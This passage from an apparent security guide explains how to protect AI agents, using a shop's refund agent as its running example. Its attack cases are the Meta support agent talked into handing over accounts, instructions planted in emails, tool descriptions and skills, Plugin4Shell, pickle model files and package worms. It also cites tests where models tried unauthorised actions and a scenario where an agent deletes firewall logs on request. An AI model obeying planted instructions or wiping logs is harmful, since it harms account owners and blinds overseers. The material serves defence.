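These results may differ because the two studies counted different files. Zarzycki counted only the main AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files of active projects with at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Madatha included little-known projects, left out AGENTS.md, and counted everything in the folders where Claude Code keeps its configuration, such as definitions of specialised agents. His 6,145 files came from 846 repositories, so a few projects with dozens of copied files could have a large effect on the total. Developers probably revise their main instruction file and leave many of the smaller files unchanged. If so, a team that reviews only the main file would miss files that nobody has read for months.

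Madatha found that 10.1 per cent of files are exact copies of files in unrelated repositories. About four-fifths of the files behind this figure are pipeline files, so it does not measure how often agent instructions are copied. Zarzycki found that only 1.0 per cent of projects had instructions nearly identical to another owner's.

AI coding agents and ordinary development tools also edit instruction files. Zarzycki found that 24.5 per cent of 106,279 commits to these files carried the mark of an AI coding agent. The marks do not show which words the agent wrote, and some agents leave no mark. The development server of Next.js, a web framework, had inserted its own block of text in the files of 44 projects. A rule that a named person must approve every edit also covers these changes.

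Instruction files also tend to grow. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories and found that the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. Two-thirds of all disappearances happened in commits that removed at least three-quarters of a file. Chakrabarti argues that files grow because developers can add a line easily but can delete one safely only if they know why it is there. Testing lines one at a time does not reliably show which are needed, because two lines that do the same job each look unnecessary while the other remains. To be certain, a developer would have to test every combination of lines, or about 550 billion combinations for the median file of 39 instructions.

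Chakrabarti tested a remedy in which a model maintained a prompt over 51 rounds and could add a comment beside each instruction giving the reason for it. The model that carried out the tasks never saw the comments. Prompts without comments ended up 211 per cent larger than a reference prompt, and prompts with comments only 1.4 per cent larger, while both met 44 per cent of the hidden requirements. Most of these requirements were simple points of form, such as the number of paragraphs, so the result may not hold for a refund policy. Recording reasons takes very little effort, but it is rare. Zarzycki found no stated reason for 74.0 per cent of instructions. The shop could write "courier strike, delete after 31 October" beside the line about late parcels, and have the scaffold remove the comment before it builds the model's input.

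### Models that change or disappear

Pinning means fixing a component to one exact version. The shop can pin a package by its hash, but the weights of a rented model stay with the provider, so the shop has only the model's identifier. Providers often offer both dated identifiers, which refer to one version of a model, and aliases, such as `supplier-large` without the date, which refer to whichever version the provider currently recommends. If the manifest contains an alias, the model can change while the manifest stays the same.

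A dated identifier relies on the provider's promise to keep the model the same, and the provider may still change the software that runs it. The shop can check for unexpected changes by running 50 fixed emails through the agent every day. If the failure rate rose from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, the average would rise from one failure every two days to five every two days, which is easy to miss on any one day. Over a week, the shop would expect around 17 failures instead of three or four, which is hard to explain by chance.

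Pinning the model version makes sense because a team tunes its prompt to a particular model. Anthropic says that each of its models behaves slightly differently and that it adjusts Claude Code before every model release. It added the harmful line about length because its new model was wordier than the last one, and it now wants instructions written for one model to apply only to that model. Some of the documented changes that Tafreshipour and colleagues found were also adjustments for a new model. If the shop's model upgraded automatically, customers would be using the old prompt with the new model before the shop had tested them together.

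Automatic upgrades have advantages too. A newer model may make fewer mistakes or resist prompt injection better, and a team that stays on its pinned version doesn't get any such improvements. A pinned version also becomes unavailable when the provider retires it. A team that ignores new versions until it receives a retirement notice has to change the model, adjust the prompt and repeat the tests in a hurry.

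For an agent that pays out money, pinning is the better choice if the shop treats each pin as temporary. The shop can run its test set on each successor model soon after release, submit the new identifier for review, and move customers over in stages. If the manifest records the announced retirement date, the pipeline can warn the team months ahead. An alias may be good enough for a tool that only drafts summaries for staff who read the originals anyway.

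Once the provider retires the June model, the shop also can no longer run release 41, even though it still has the manifest. If a customer disputes a refund decision a year later, the shop will have to rely on its logs. With an open-weight model, the shop could keep the weights and record their hash, but it would have to run and protect the machines itself.

### Memory outside the repository

The manifest can pin the version of the code that reads and writes the agent's notes, but the notes change every few emails. Release 41 may therefore treat the same request differently on Monday and Friday, even though its settings are the same. To explain a decision, the shop needs to know which notes the scaffold loaded, and a log of the model's full input already contains them. If each note also includes its date, the email that prompted it and the release that wrote it, staff can trace a strange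 decision to its origin without keeping copies of the whole memory.

Full snapshots are worth taking before a release that changes the format of the notes, since the older code might be unable to read the new format if the shop has to roll back. They are also worth taking before a mass edit or deletion. Staff should take one at the start of an investigation too, because the agent keeps writing to memory while they work. The test set also needs a fixed memory, but the shop can fill it with invented customers.

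Each snapshot of the real memory is another copy of customers' names, purchases and complaints. A shop that takes one every night and keeps it for 90 days has 90 copies to protect, and a thief needs only one. When a customer asks the shop to delete her data, staff have to remove it from all 90. Encrypting each customer's notes with a separate key makes this easier, because destroying a customer's key makes her notes unreadable in every copy. If the shop only wants to know whether the memory has changed, it can store a hash instead, which reveals almost nothing about the contents but can't be used to restore them.

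Restoring a snapshot taken before a false note arrived removes that note, along with every genuine note the agent has saved since the snapshot. It also brings back the data of customers who have since asked for deletion, unless the shop has destroyed the encryption keys for that data or kept a list of the requests and carries them out again.

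## Protecting APIs, credentials and permissions

The refund agent's manifest records a permission policy, including the £100 approval limit, but some program has to apply that policy to every refund. Many agent systems rely on the model to do this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 5 of 14 policy layers in production systems depend on the model following text in its input, such as a coding agent's rules file. A prompt injection that contradicts this text can override it. The shop can still describe its policy in the prompt so that the model proposes sensible refunds, but ordinary code should enforce the policy.

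### Authentication, authorisation and the confused deputy

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorisation determines whether that person or program may have what the request asks for. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who logs in correctly and asks an agent for everyone's salary. She has no right to read the personnel database, but the agent does, because it also handles administrative work. If the agent runs the query with its own rights, she gets the salaries even though authentication worked.

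The agent has then become a confused deputy, the kind of program that David C compared LLMs to. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic example of a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory, where the billing file was also kept. A user could name the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler would overwrite it using a permission that the user never had.

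The refund agent runs the same risk whenever the model copies something from an email into a tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One of the messages requests a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading, and the finance agent pays with a valid credential. The payment service can confirm who called it but has no way to detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

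### One refund from request to log entry

When a customer emails a shop's agent about a £40 kettle that arrived cracked, her email address is weak evidence of who she is, because senders can forge it. The scaffold therefore replies with a link to the shop's website, where she logs in and confirms that she wants a refund on order 4821. Her login authenticates her, and her confirmation delegates to the agent the authority to request a refund on that order only.

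The agent also needs its own identity. If it used a staff member's password, the shop could not tell its refunds from hers, or block the agent without blocking her too. ASD's ACSC and its partner cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance recommend giving each agent a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. They also recommend keeping a registry of approved agents and denying access to any agent or key not in it. In an interview summarised in Help Net Security's *Week in review*, Vinay Thakker of KloudStax adds that an agent acting for somebody should carry that person's identity as well as its own.

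A small program run by the shop checks the agent's certificate and the customer's confirmation, then issues an access token, which is a temporary pass unrelated to the tokens of text that a model reads. The token is valid for five minutes and for one refund of up to £40 on order 4821. The scaffold holds it, and the model never sees it. The Five Eyes agencies recommend such just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions, and want short-lived secrets to replace permanent ones. A thief could use a stolen permanent payment key until somebody noticed, but could use this token only to refund the customer for that order before the five minutes ran out.

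The model now outputs a call for a £40 refund. The scaffold sends it, with the token, to a refund service, which is a separate program between the agent and the payment company. The check on refund amounts used to be part of the scaffold, where an attacker who altered the scaffold could have removed it. The refund service checks five things:

| Item | Where the service finds it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
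| Order | The token | It belongs to the customer who confirmed the request |
| Amount | The model's call | It is no more than the price paid, less earlier refunds |
| Destination | The original payment record | The money returns to the card that paid |
| Staff approval | The approval system | It is present if the amount exceeds £100 |
| Serial number | The token | No refund has used it before |

Only the amount comes from the model. If the shop had already refunded £15 because the kettle was late, the service would reject a £40 refund and accept one of £25. The serial number prevents double payment. If the connection fails and the scaffold resends the request, the service recognises the number and returns the earlier result.

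These checks limit the loss from a wrong judgement to the price of one order, refunded to the card used to buy it. They cannot establish that the kettle is cracked, so the model or a member of staff still has to judge the customer's claim, and a customer who lies convincingly still gets her money back.

After the refund goes through, the service writes a log entry with the time, customer, agent, release number, order, amount and token serial number. It also logs refusals, because several in a row may be an early sign of an attack. The Five Eyes agencies advise against giving agents write access to logs. In one of their scenarios, someone outside the privileged IT group asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

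If the customer cancels two minutes after confirming, the token is still valid for another three minutes. *DelegateGuard* (2026) calls this problem stale authority. The refund service can avoid it by rechecking her confirmation just before paying. The problem is larger when several agents pass work to one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that withdrawing a permission has to interrupt tasks already in progress, and that agents may keep running after their supervisor has stopped.

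### Meta's account recovery agent

In March 2026, Meta announced that it was extending AI support, including the ability to reset passwords, to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes how attackers then took over accounts, including those of Sephora and the Obama White House, reportedly by asking the support agent to link a new email address to the target's account. In one video, the attacker gives the target's username and his own email address, and promises to send back the verification code. That code proves only that he can read mail at that address, not that he owns the account.

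Meta wrote in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, that the AI tool had "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate code path. Because of the bug, the system did not properly check that the email address in a request matched the one on the account, and it sent password reset links to strangers. The strangers could then log in unless the account owner used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

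The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, a breach start date of 17 April and a discovery date of 31 May. Meta described its count for Nebraska as an upper bound because some account owners may have reset their own passwords, and the total probably has the same limitation. The dates are also uncertain. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* cites a report that traces the method to late March, and says Meta shipped an emergency fix on 29 May, two days before the stated discovery.

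Accounts also differ on how much the attackers had to persuade the model. Hackaday treats the case as prompt injection and describes screenshots in which an attacker, asked for a code, persuades the agent to change the password without one. Meta's letter mentions only the missing check. In either case, a server-side check that allowed reset links to go only to the address already on file would have stopped the attack, whatever the attacker told the agent.

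The check must cover every action the agent can take. If the agent sends reset links only to the address on file but can also change that address, an attacker can have it changed and then request a link. Changing the address therefore needs its own proof, such as a code sent to the old one. Weaker evidence, such as the user's location, is not enough. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) reports that Meta appeared to verify ownership by location, and according to Hackaday the attackers used a VPN to appear to be somewhere else.

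Some people need account recovery because they have lost access to their old email, and they would fail a strict check. They need a slower route, perhaps with trained staff and a waiting period during which the company sends warnings to the old address. 404 Media reported that users whose accounts had been stolen had no way to reach a human. Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the reset links it had generated, and promised to fix the check before relaunching it.

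### What individual checks leave out

Other developers could easily make the same omission. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three kits for building agents: LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. All three let developers choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none checks whether a particular call is allowed with the values it contains. A schema can reject a badly formatted account number, but it will accept an attacker's account number if the format is correct. The audit did not cover any further checks that Stripe's own servers may make.

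Mellafe Zuvic proposes ScopeGate, a program that checks each tool call in a fixed order. The tool must appear in the policy, restricted arguments must have values from an approved list, and any amount of money must be within a set range. Calls with side effects may also need an idempotency key, a unique identifier that stops a repeated call from taking effect twice. ScopeGate refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error in the check. Operators supply the policy, which never comes from a model's output, because an injection that corrupted a call could then also corrupt the rule used to check it.

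An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's program rejected payment amounts greater than a ceiling, but it accepted NaN ("not a number"), a special numeric value that is not greater than anything. The corrected version requires the amount to be between zero and the ceiling, which excludes NaN. It stopped all 48 prepared attacks and 29 unauthorised attempts by a model that could read the reason for each refusal and try again. Mellafe Zuvic was testing his own program with simulated payments. Because the program always gives the same answer to the same input, the results show which attacks it withstands, not how often it would fail against attacks in general.

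The same paper reports a test of 27 models using planted instructions disguised as part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60 per cent of trials, and the 15 flagship models did so in 19 per cent. The difference matters to a shop that receives thousands of emails and might pick a cheap model for that reason.

A check that considers one call at a time can miss a harmful series, such as the run of £90 refunds that each stay under the £100 limit. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with FORGE, which records the messages and tool results that may have influenced each action and applies rules to that history. One rule resembles Willison's test and blocks any external message that depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Every legitimate reply from the refund agent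 would break this rule, so the shop would need a narrower one that blocks a reply if the order belongs to anyone except the recipient. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

Agents can also break a policy by leaving something out. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes skipped steps, such as identifying the customer or asking for confirmation, and notes that checks on single actions do not guide an agent through a procedure. The refund service enforces these two steps by refusing to pay without a token. It would not detect an agent's failure to tell a customer why her claim had been refused, because no refund call follows.

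A second model can also review each call. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that a reimplementation of PolicyGuard, which works this way, increased the average running time of simulated airline conversations by 74 per cent. It needed 347 extra model calls in 250 simulations, whereas a check in fixed code ran in microseconds without any. The same injection may also work on the second model. Model review is more useful for rules that are hard to write as code, such as "be generous to regular customers", provided that the fixed limits still apply.

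### The interface that customers use

An API (application programming interface) is the agreed way for one program to send requests to another. The shop has to protect both the API that carries customers' requests to the agent and the APIs that the agent calls.

Customers must log in before the agent acts for them, and the scaffold should take the customer number from the login. If the model supplied the number, an email that falsely claims to come from another customer could cause it to supply that customer's number. The scaffold adds the number to every database query and uses it to keep each customer's memory, uploaded files and cached answers separate. Developers can easily forget to separate the cache, which stores recent answers to save money. If the cache matches requests by wording alone, a customer who asks "Where is my order?" might receive another customer's address.

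The shop also needs limits on use. Google and Mandiant researchers found that criminals who broke into companies' cloud accounts sometimes ran up more than $100,000 in AI charges in a day, and Help Net Security puts the largest bills at up to $1 million. Unbounded consumption, which is on OWASP's list, can also happen without a break-in. The shop could allow each customer ten emails a day, each email twelve model calls, and the whole agent £200 of model use a day. With only the overall limit, an attacker could use up the day's budget and stop refunds for everybody. The customer and email limits make that harder, especially if only people with a recent order can use the agent.

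### Keys and outgoing connections

When the agent calls other systems, each program should have a key that covers only its own work. The lookup tool's key can read orders but not edit them, and the refund service's key can return money to a card but not transfer it elsewhere. Keys for publishing new releases stay in the pipeline, where the agent cannot access them. As an example of excessive access, the Five Eyes agencies describe a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. They also recommend checking authorisation on every request through a central service and barring agents from changing their own privileges.

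These limits also apply between agents. If the shop adds an agent that drafts replies, that agent should get the order details it needs but no refund token. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) goes further, requiring that a system be able to trace the authority at every step cryptographically to a grant by a human. The token for order 4821 meets this requirement if it contains a signed reference to the customer's confirmation.

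A network allowlist restricts the addresses that a machine can contact. The scaffold needs to reach the model provider, the order database, the mail server and the refund service, so the firewall can block everything else. If an attacker finds a flaw in one of the scaffold's code libraries, he cannot send the shop's records directly to his own server. He may still be able to email them, because the mail server is on the list. The scaffold should therefore set the recipient of every reply itself, using the customer's registered address.

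API keys belong in a secret store, a program that encrypts them, releases each one only to approved programs, and records every retrieval. For example, a refund service gets the payment company's key from the store and adds it to the outgoing request. The model only has to name the tool and the amount, so its input doesn't need to include the key.

A key in the prompt would go to the model provider with every request, and a planted instruction might get the model to repeat the key in a reply. A key in memory would be loaded again in later runs and remain in every snapshot. Logs are risky because support staff and outside contractors may be able to read them, often for months. Keys usually end up in logs by accident, when a program records a complete request or error message. The shop can have its logging code remove keys, and test this by sending a fake key through the system. If a real key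 leaks, the shop has to replace it, because deleting the log entry doesn't delete copies.

### Approval, fixed rules and sandboxes

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits the files, programs and network addresses that a process can reach. It solves a different problem from human approval or fixed rules:

| Control | What it stops | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Suspicious requests that break no written rule | Bad requests that look normal, or that staff approve in haste | Staff time and slower refunds |
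| Fixed rules in code | Any call outside the rules, however persuasive the email | Harmful calls within the rules | Programming and upkeep; refusal of some fair claims |
| Sandbox | Access to files, programs and addresses outside it | Misuse of the tools and credentials inside it | Setup work; tasks that fail for lack of access |

Human approval works poorly when staff have to approve everything. Suppose the shop issues 300 refunds a day and an employee spends one minute on each, or five hours in total. If three requests are fraudulent, she sees 99 legitimate requests for every fraudulent one and may start clicking "approve" without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. If the refund service enforces the fixed rules and sends her only the 15 refunds above £100, she can spend four minutes on each and finish in an hour.

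The Five Eyes agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, a planted instruction could cause it to classify a large refund as routine.

How useful a sandbox is depends on what the agent does. In 2026, Microsoft announced MXC, a framework that can confine an agent to certain files or run it in a virtual machine. Hackaday questioned how much this would help, since agents typically also hold tokens for their users' email and cloud accounts. The refund agent runs no code of its own, so a sandbox mainly protects the shop from flaws in the scaffold. A sandbox is more useful for a coding agent, which runs commands it has just written, because nobody can list every harmful command in advance.

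### The Agent Control Standard

Each agent framework has its own place to insert a check, so a team that switches frameworks may have to rebuild its checks. The Agent Control Standard is an attempt to make these checks portable. Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* dates version 0.1.0 to 27 May 2026, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation.

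The standard defines the messages between an agent and a separate program called a Guardian Agent. It specifies 16 hooks, which are points in a run where the agent's software can report what is about to happen or has just happened. Hooks include the arrival of a user's message, a tool call and its result, and the saving of a memory. The Guardian replies with one of five verdicts: allow, deny, modify, ask or defer. In the shop's system, the refund service's rules could run inside the Guardian and deny a £60 refund on the £40 kettle before the call left the scaffold.

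Every request has a unique number and a timestamp so that the Guardian can reject copies. Each session is recorded as a chain of hashes, each of which depends on the one before it, so an old entry that is later changed no longer matches the rest of the chain. The basic version requires the chain to cover only a description of each step. To detect a change to a refund amount, the shop would need the optional audit profile, which adds a hash of each request's contents. Digital signatures and an inventory of the agent's models, tools and MCP servers are also optional.

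Microsoft publishes a different standard with the same initials, the *Agent Control Specification*, which uses a portable file to define where and when a system evaluates its policies. Under either standard, the shop still has to set its own refund limits, and a Guardian with a poorly written rule will issue correctly formatted approvals for bad refunds. When OWASP's standard launched in May, a working group was still defining agent identity and short-lived credentials, so a shop that adopted that version would have had to design its own tokens.

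## Choosing, pinning and checking third-party components

The refund service checks every refund the model requests, but third-party code inside the scaffold can do damage without involving the model. A library can read customers' emails and copy the scaffold's credentials as soon as the scaffold loads it. So the shop has to check outside components before installing them, and again when they change.

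Developers have long had this problem with packages, the ready-made code they download from registries such as npm (JavaScript) and PyPI (Python). Badlani (2026) describes in *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* how open-source developers gradually introduced two-factor authentication for publishers, digital signatures and records of a package's origin. Badlani argues that the agent ecosystem then started again from the assumption that anyone can publish. Agent components are also harder to check because many contain instructions for a model as well as code.

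### Admitting a component

The agent now needs delivery dates to apply the shop's rule on late parcels. A developer finds `parcel-dates`, a fictional MCP server that gets these dates from couriers. It is an npm package and would run on the shop's own machine.

A developer choosing a package first checks who publishes it. A package whose name is one letter off may come from an attacker, so she follows the link on the project's own website instead of searching the registry. She also checks how long the current owner has had the project, because someone who takes over an account also gains its reputation. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, Air Security, a company that sells protection for agents, found 925 skills in active use that had been hijacked from their original maintainers and had reached 134,000 agents.

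Next she reads the code, looking mainly for commands that run during installation, network addresses, and any files or keys it opens. She also reads the tool descriptions, since the model will receive them. A skill would be harder to judge. According to a Noma Security white paper, summarised in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), a team can log the parameters of an MCP tool call and match them to known actions, but the effect of a skill's text depends on the conversation around it. The shop would have to run a skill in a test environment and watch which commands it triggers.

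A skill may also instruct an agent to use other components, including some that don't exist. Aikido, a security company, found 237 repositories with skills that instruct agents to run `react-codeshift`, a package that nobody had published. Almost all the repositories were copies of one original. An Aikido researcher registered the name and recorded about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for automatic scanners, and then one to four a day. Aikido attributes the later downloads to agents following the instruction, because downloads of unused packages usually drop to zero. An attacker who had registered the name first could have run code on any machine where an agent followed the instruction.

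Scanners can speed up reading a third-party component's code, but they don't replace that reading. Pluto Security tested five public scanners on malicious MCP servers, and several reported no problems. The developer should also keep real keys off the scanning machine. SC Media reports that when an Anthropic model published a malicious package on PyPI during an evaluation, a security scanner installed it and exposed credentials.

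If she is satisfied, she pins the package and everything it depends on by hash. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* that pinned MCP servers silently pulled in new dependencies in tests by the company Corelight. This can happen when a package accepts a range of versions of a dependency. If `parcel-dates` 2.3.1 accepts any 4.x version of a networking library, the same pinned release may install version 4.8 on Monday and 4.9 on Friday. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version and hash of every package, including indirect dependencies, so the installer can reject anything else.

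The pipeline then adds the package to the bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. Each entry contains the component's name, version, supplier and hash, and identifies the component that required it. The two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also describe models and datasets, and a list that includes these is called an AI-BOM. The release manifest can include the list's hash. When a malicious version of a component is reported, staff can search the list for its name and find out within minutes which releases contain it. The list doesn't show whether a component is safe.

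Each update goes through the same steps, except that the developer reads only the changes since the approved version. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found attackers who cloned existing skills and later added code that steals credentials. A team that read only the first version of such a skill would have approved it. One family of malicious skills reached 1.7 million downloads.

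The procedure varies with the kind of component:

| Component | What to read | What to pin | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | Code, especially installation commands | The package and all its dependencies | Anything it downloads while running |
| Local MCP server | Code and tool descriptions | As for a package | The outside services that it calls |
| Skill | All instructions and scripts | Every file in the folder | Web pages and packages that its text refers to |
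| Plugin | Everything in the bundle | The commit, checked after download | Remote tools that it connects to |
| Model file | Configuration and any code beside the weights | Every file in the download | Code that the loader fetches separately |
| Remote MCP server | Tool descriptions | The descriptions and the address | All the code behind the address |

### What a hash, a signature and a provenance record prove

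If a file's hash matches the one in the lock file, the file is byte-for-byte identical to the one whose hash was recorded. The match doesn't show who wrote the file or whether it is harmless. If the developer copies the expected hash from the website that supplies the file, an attacker who controls the website can replace both the file and the hash.

A publisher signs a file by combining the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed this exact file, but not that the signer was the key's rightful owner or that the owner is honest.

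A provenance record is a signed statement from a build service that identifies the source commit a file was built from, the build instructions and the service that ran them. A package in a registry may contain code that is missing from the public repository. A developer who has read the code at a particular commit can use the record to check that the package was built from that commit.

The three kinds of evidence therefore respond differently to the same attack:

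| Attack | Hash in the lock file | Signature | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A download server swaps the approved file | Mismatch | Invalid | Doesn't match the file |
| A thief signs a new version with a stolen key | The old version stays until the shop accepts a new hash | Valid | Missing, or from the wrong build service |
| An attacker controls the publisher's build service | As above | Valid | Valid, for an infected build |
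| The publisher writes harmful code on purpose | Match, if the shop approved it | Valid | Valid |

The last row is the reason to read the code. The build-service attack is a problem for publishers, including the shop when it releases its own software.

### Plugin4Shell

Even a correct pin protects users only if the installer checks the downloaded component against it. In September 2026, Air Security published an attack called Plugin4Shell that exploited the lack of this check in the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

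These agents install plugins from marketplaces, which are catalogues that list where to fetch each plugin. As Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains, a catalogue can pin a plugin to the 40-character hash of one commit in a Git repository. To install the plugin, the agent downloads the repository and runs `git checkout` with that hash. The command also accepts branch names, so whoever controls the repository can create a branch named after the pinned hash, put different code in it and make it the default branch. The hash then matches both a branch and a commit, and Git picks the branch. The agent installs the attacker's code but reports that it successfully installed the pinned commit.

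Gemini CLI had a similar flaw. It fetched the right commit and then checked out `FETCH_HEAD`, Git's label for what it just fetched. If the repository's default branch was also named `FETCH_HEAD`, Git checked out that branch instead of the fetched commit.

The attacker's code had a different hash from the pinned one, but no agent checked it, so the attack did not have to break the hash itself. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix that checks which commit is in the working directory after the checkout and aborts unless it matches the pin.

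Victims did not have to click anything, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. An attacker could offer a harmless new version, let the marketplace review it and move the pin, and then have every agent fetch the malicious branch at its next update. GitHub prevents this by rejecting branch names that look like a full hash, but Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers accept them, Help Net Security reports. GitHub cited this restriction when asked about Copilot, and the researchers replied that Copilot also installs plugins from other hosts, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. Their objection is sound, because an attacker who publishes a plugin can choose where to host it.

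Air Security reported the flaw to all four vendors in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179, released on 16 June, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Google has deprecated Gemini CLI, will not patch it, and directs users to its newer agent, Antigravity. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had released no fix for Copilot when Air Security published its findings. Digital Matters checked the vendors' pages again on 27 September and found no Copilot change that verifies the checked-out commit.

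Air Security has a commercial interest in the story because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected. But the Codex changelog supports its technical claim with an entry about verifying plugin checkouts. The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 do not mention the fix. No CVE existed as of 18 September, so a team that searches for CVEs to decide when to update would have had no reason to install the fix quickly.

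### Model files that run code

Suppose the shop also wants its own small model to sort emails by language, and finds one on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. A file of weights should contain only numbers, but many older ones use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call any function that Python can import. An attacker can therefore add an instruction that runs an operating-system command to upload the scaffold's keys. The command runs when the file is loaded, before the model processes any emails, and the model may work normally afterwards.

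A safetensors file contains no such instructions, so the loader has nothing to execute. The file begins with an index that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is the weights. Recent versions of PyTorch, the library that produced many of the older files, reduce the danger of pickle by blocking calls to functions outside an approved list unless the user turns the restriction off.

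A model download can be unsafe even if the weights are safe, because it usually includes a configuration file and sometimes Python code for the loader to run. Pluto Security found that one setting in a configuration file could make Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading models, run an attacker's code (CVE-2026-4372). Developers should therefore review and pin every file in the download, and load a new model for the first time in a sandbox without network access.

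Model signing extends signatures to the whole download. The publisher hashes every file and signs the list of hashes, so a customer can detect an altered, missing or added file. A valid signature doesn't show that the model is safe. Loading a signed pickle file still runs any code in it. If somebody trained the model to misclassify emails that contain a certain phrase before the publisher signed it, the signature will still be valid, and the shop would have to find the fault by testing.

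### How common harmful components are

Counts of harmful components depend heavily on who counts and what they include. OX Security, a security software vendor, analysed 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills between July and October 2026 for its report *Plug and Pray*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22 per cent of the MCP servers OX flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (instructions planted in a tool's description), and 16 per cent contained code that runs on installation or import. Among flagged skills, 26 per cent contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, none contained code that runs on installation or import, and 44 per cent contained instructions to send data out.

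These figures are shares of flagged components, so they describe how suspicious components attack, not how common they are. If OX had flagged one MCP server in a hundred, the 22 per cent would amount to about one server in 450. The figures are still a reason to read a skill's text as carefully as its code, because a scanner that looked only for code that runs on installation would have caught none of the flagged skills.

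OX also reports that 82 per cent of malicious MCP servers were already malicious in the first version it observed. A team that only compared new versions with old ones would miss most of them. The share may be too high, though, since a server that turned malicious before OX started watching would count as malicious from the start. The publishers of MCP servers are also harder to identify than those of ordinary packages. OX found a source owner for 70 per cent of MCP servers, compared with 93 per cent of npm packages.

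OX gains customers if buyers conclude that their existing tools miss these threats. It has also used a broad definition of a vulnerability before. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* describes an earlier OX report on software that starts local MCP servers with a command from a configuration file. OX showed that the command ran even when no server started, and called this a systemic flaw. Anthropic rejected the claim because a user has to approve the change to the file. Both accepted that the command runs but disagreed about who is responsible for it. The new percentages could also change considerably if different criteria were used for what to flag.

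Academic studies have measured more ordinary weaknesses across many servers. Hasan and colleagues (2025) were the first to do this on a large scale, according to *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026). They used static analysis to check 1,899 MCP servers for vulnerabilities and maintenance problems. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) covers 8,401 projects from six marketplaces, most of them servers, and classes more than half as low-value or abandoned. It also reports that projects rely on the same few libraries, so one bad release could affect many servers. It finds encouraging use of input validation in some programming languages.

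*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested live servers on the internet. It found that 91.8 per cent had no OAuth, a standard way of authorising access, and that 687 tools let callers run shell commands without access controls. The OAuth figure overstates the danger, because some of those servers may use another kind of key and a public weather server may need none, but uncontrolled shell access is much harder to excuse. The study also found that 41.6 per cent of the servers disappeared between two rounds of measurement about 72 hours apart.

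Snyk, another security vendor, found a critical problem in 13.4 per cent of nearly 4,000 skills and at least one flaw in 36.8 per cent. Its total includes careless mistakes such as keys left in the code, so it can't be compared with OX's figures for suspicious components. Scanners also have weaknesses. The scanner in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) combines fixed rules with language models that assess each skill, and a skill's author could write text to mislead the models.

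None of these studies measures how often a component harmed someone who installed it, so they are better evidence for what to check than for how likely any one server is to be bad. For `parcel-dates`, a known owner and readable code matter more than a population average.

### The package worms of 2026

A package worm usually starts when a developer's computer or a build machine installs an infected package. The malware searches the machine for publishing credentials and uses them to release infected versions of other packages, whose users become the next victims. Two waves of self-propagating malware, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, attacked development environments in May and June 2026. SC Media, summarising a report by OWASP, says the first wave compromised more than 170 packages with over 518 million downloads in total. The download count measures the packages' popularity, and the number of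 infected machines was probably far smaller.

OpenAI confirmed that the first wave compromised two employees' devices and that the attackers stole a limited amount of credential material. The company then replaced certificates. A later wave put backdoors into 32 Red Hat packages for cloud services and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories.

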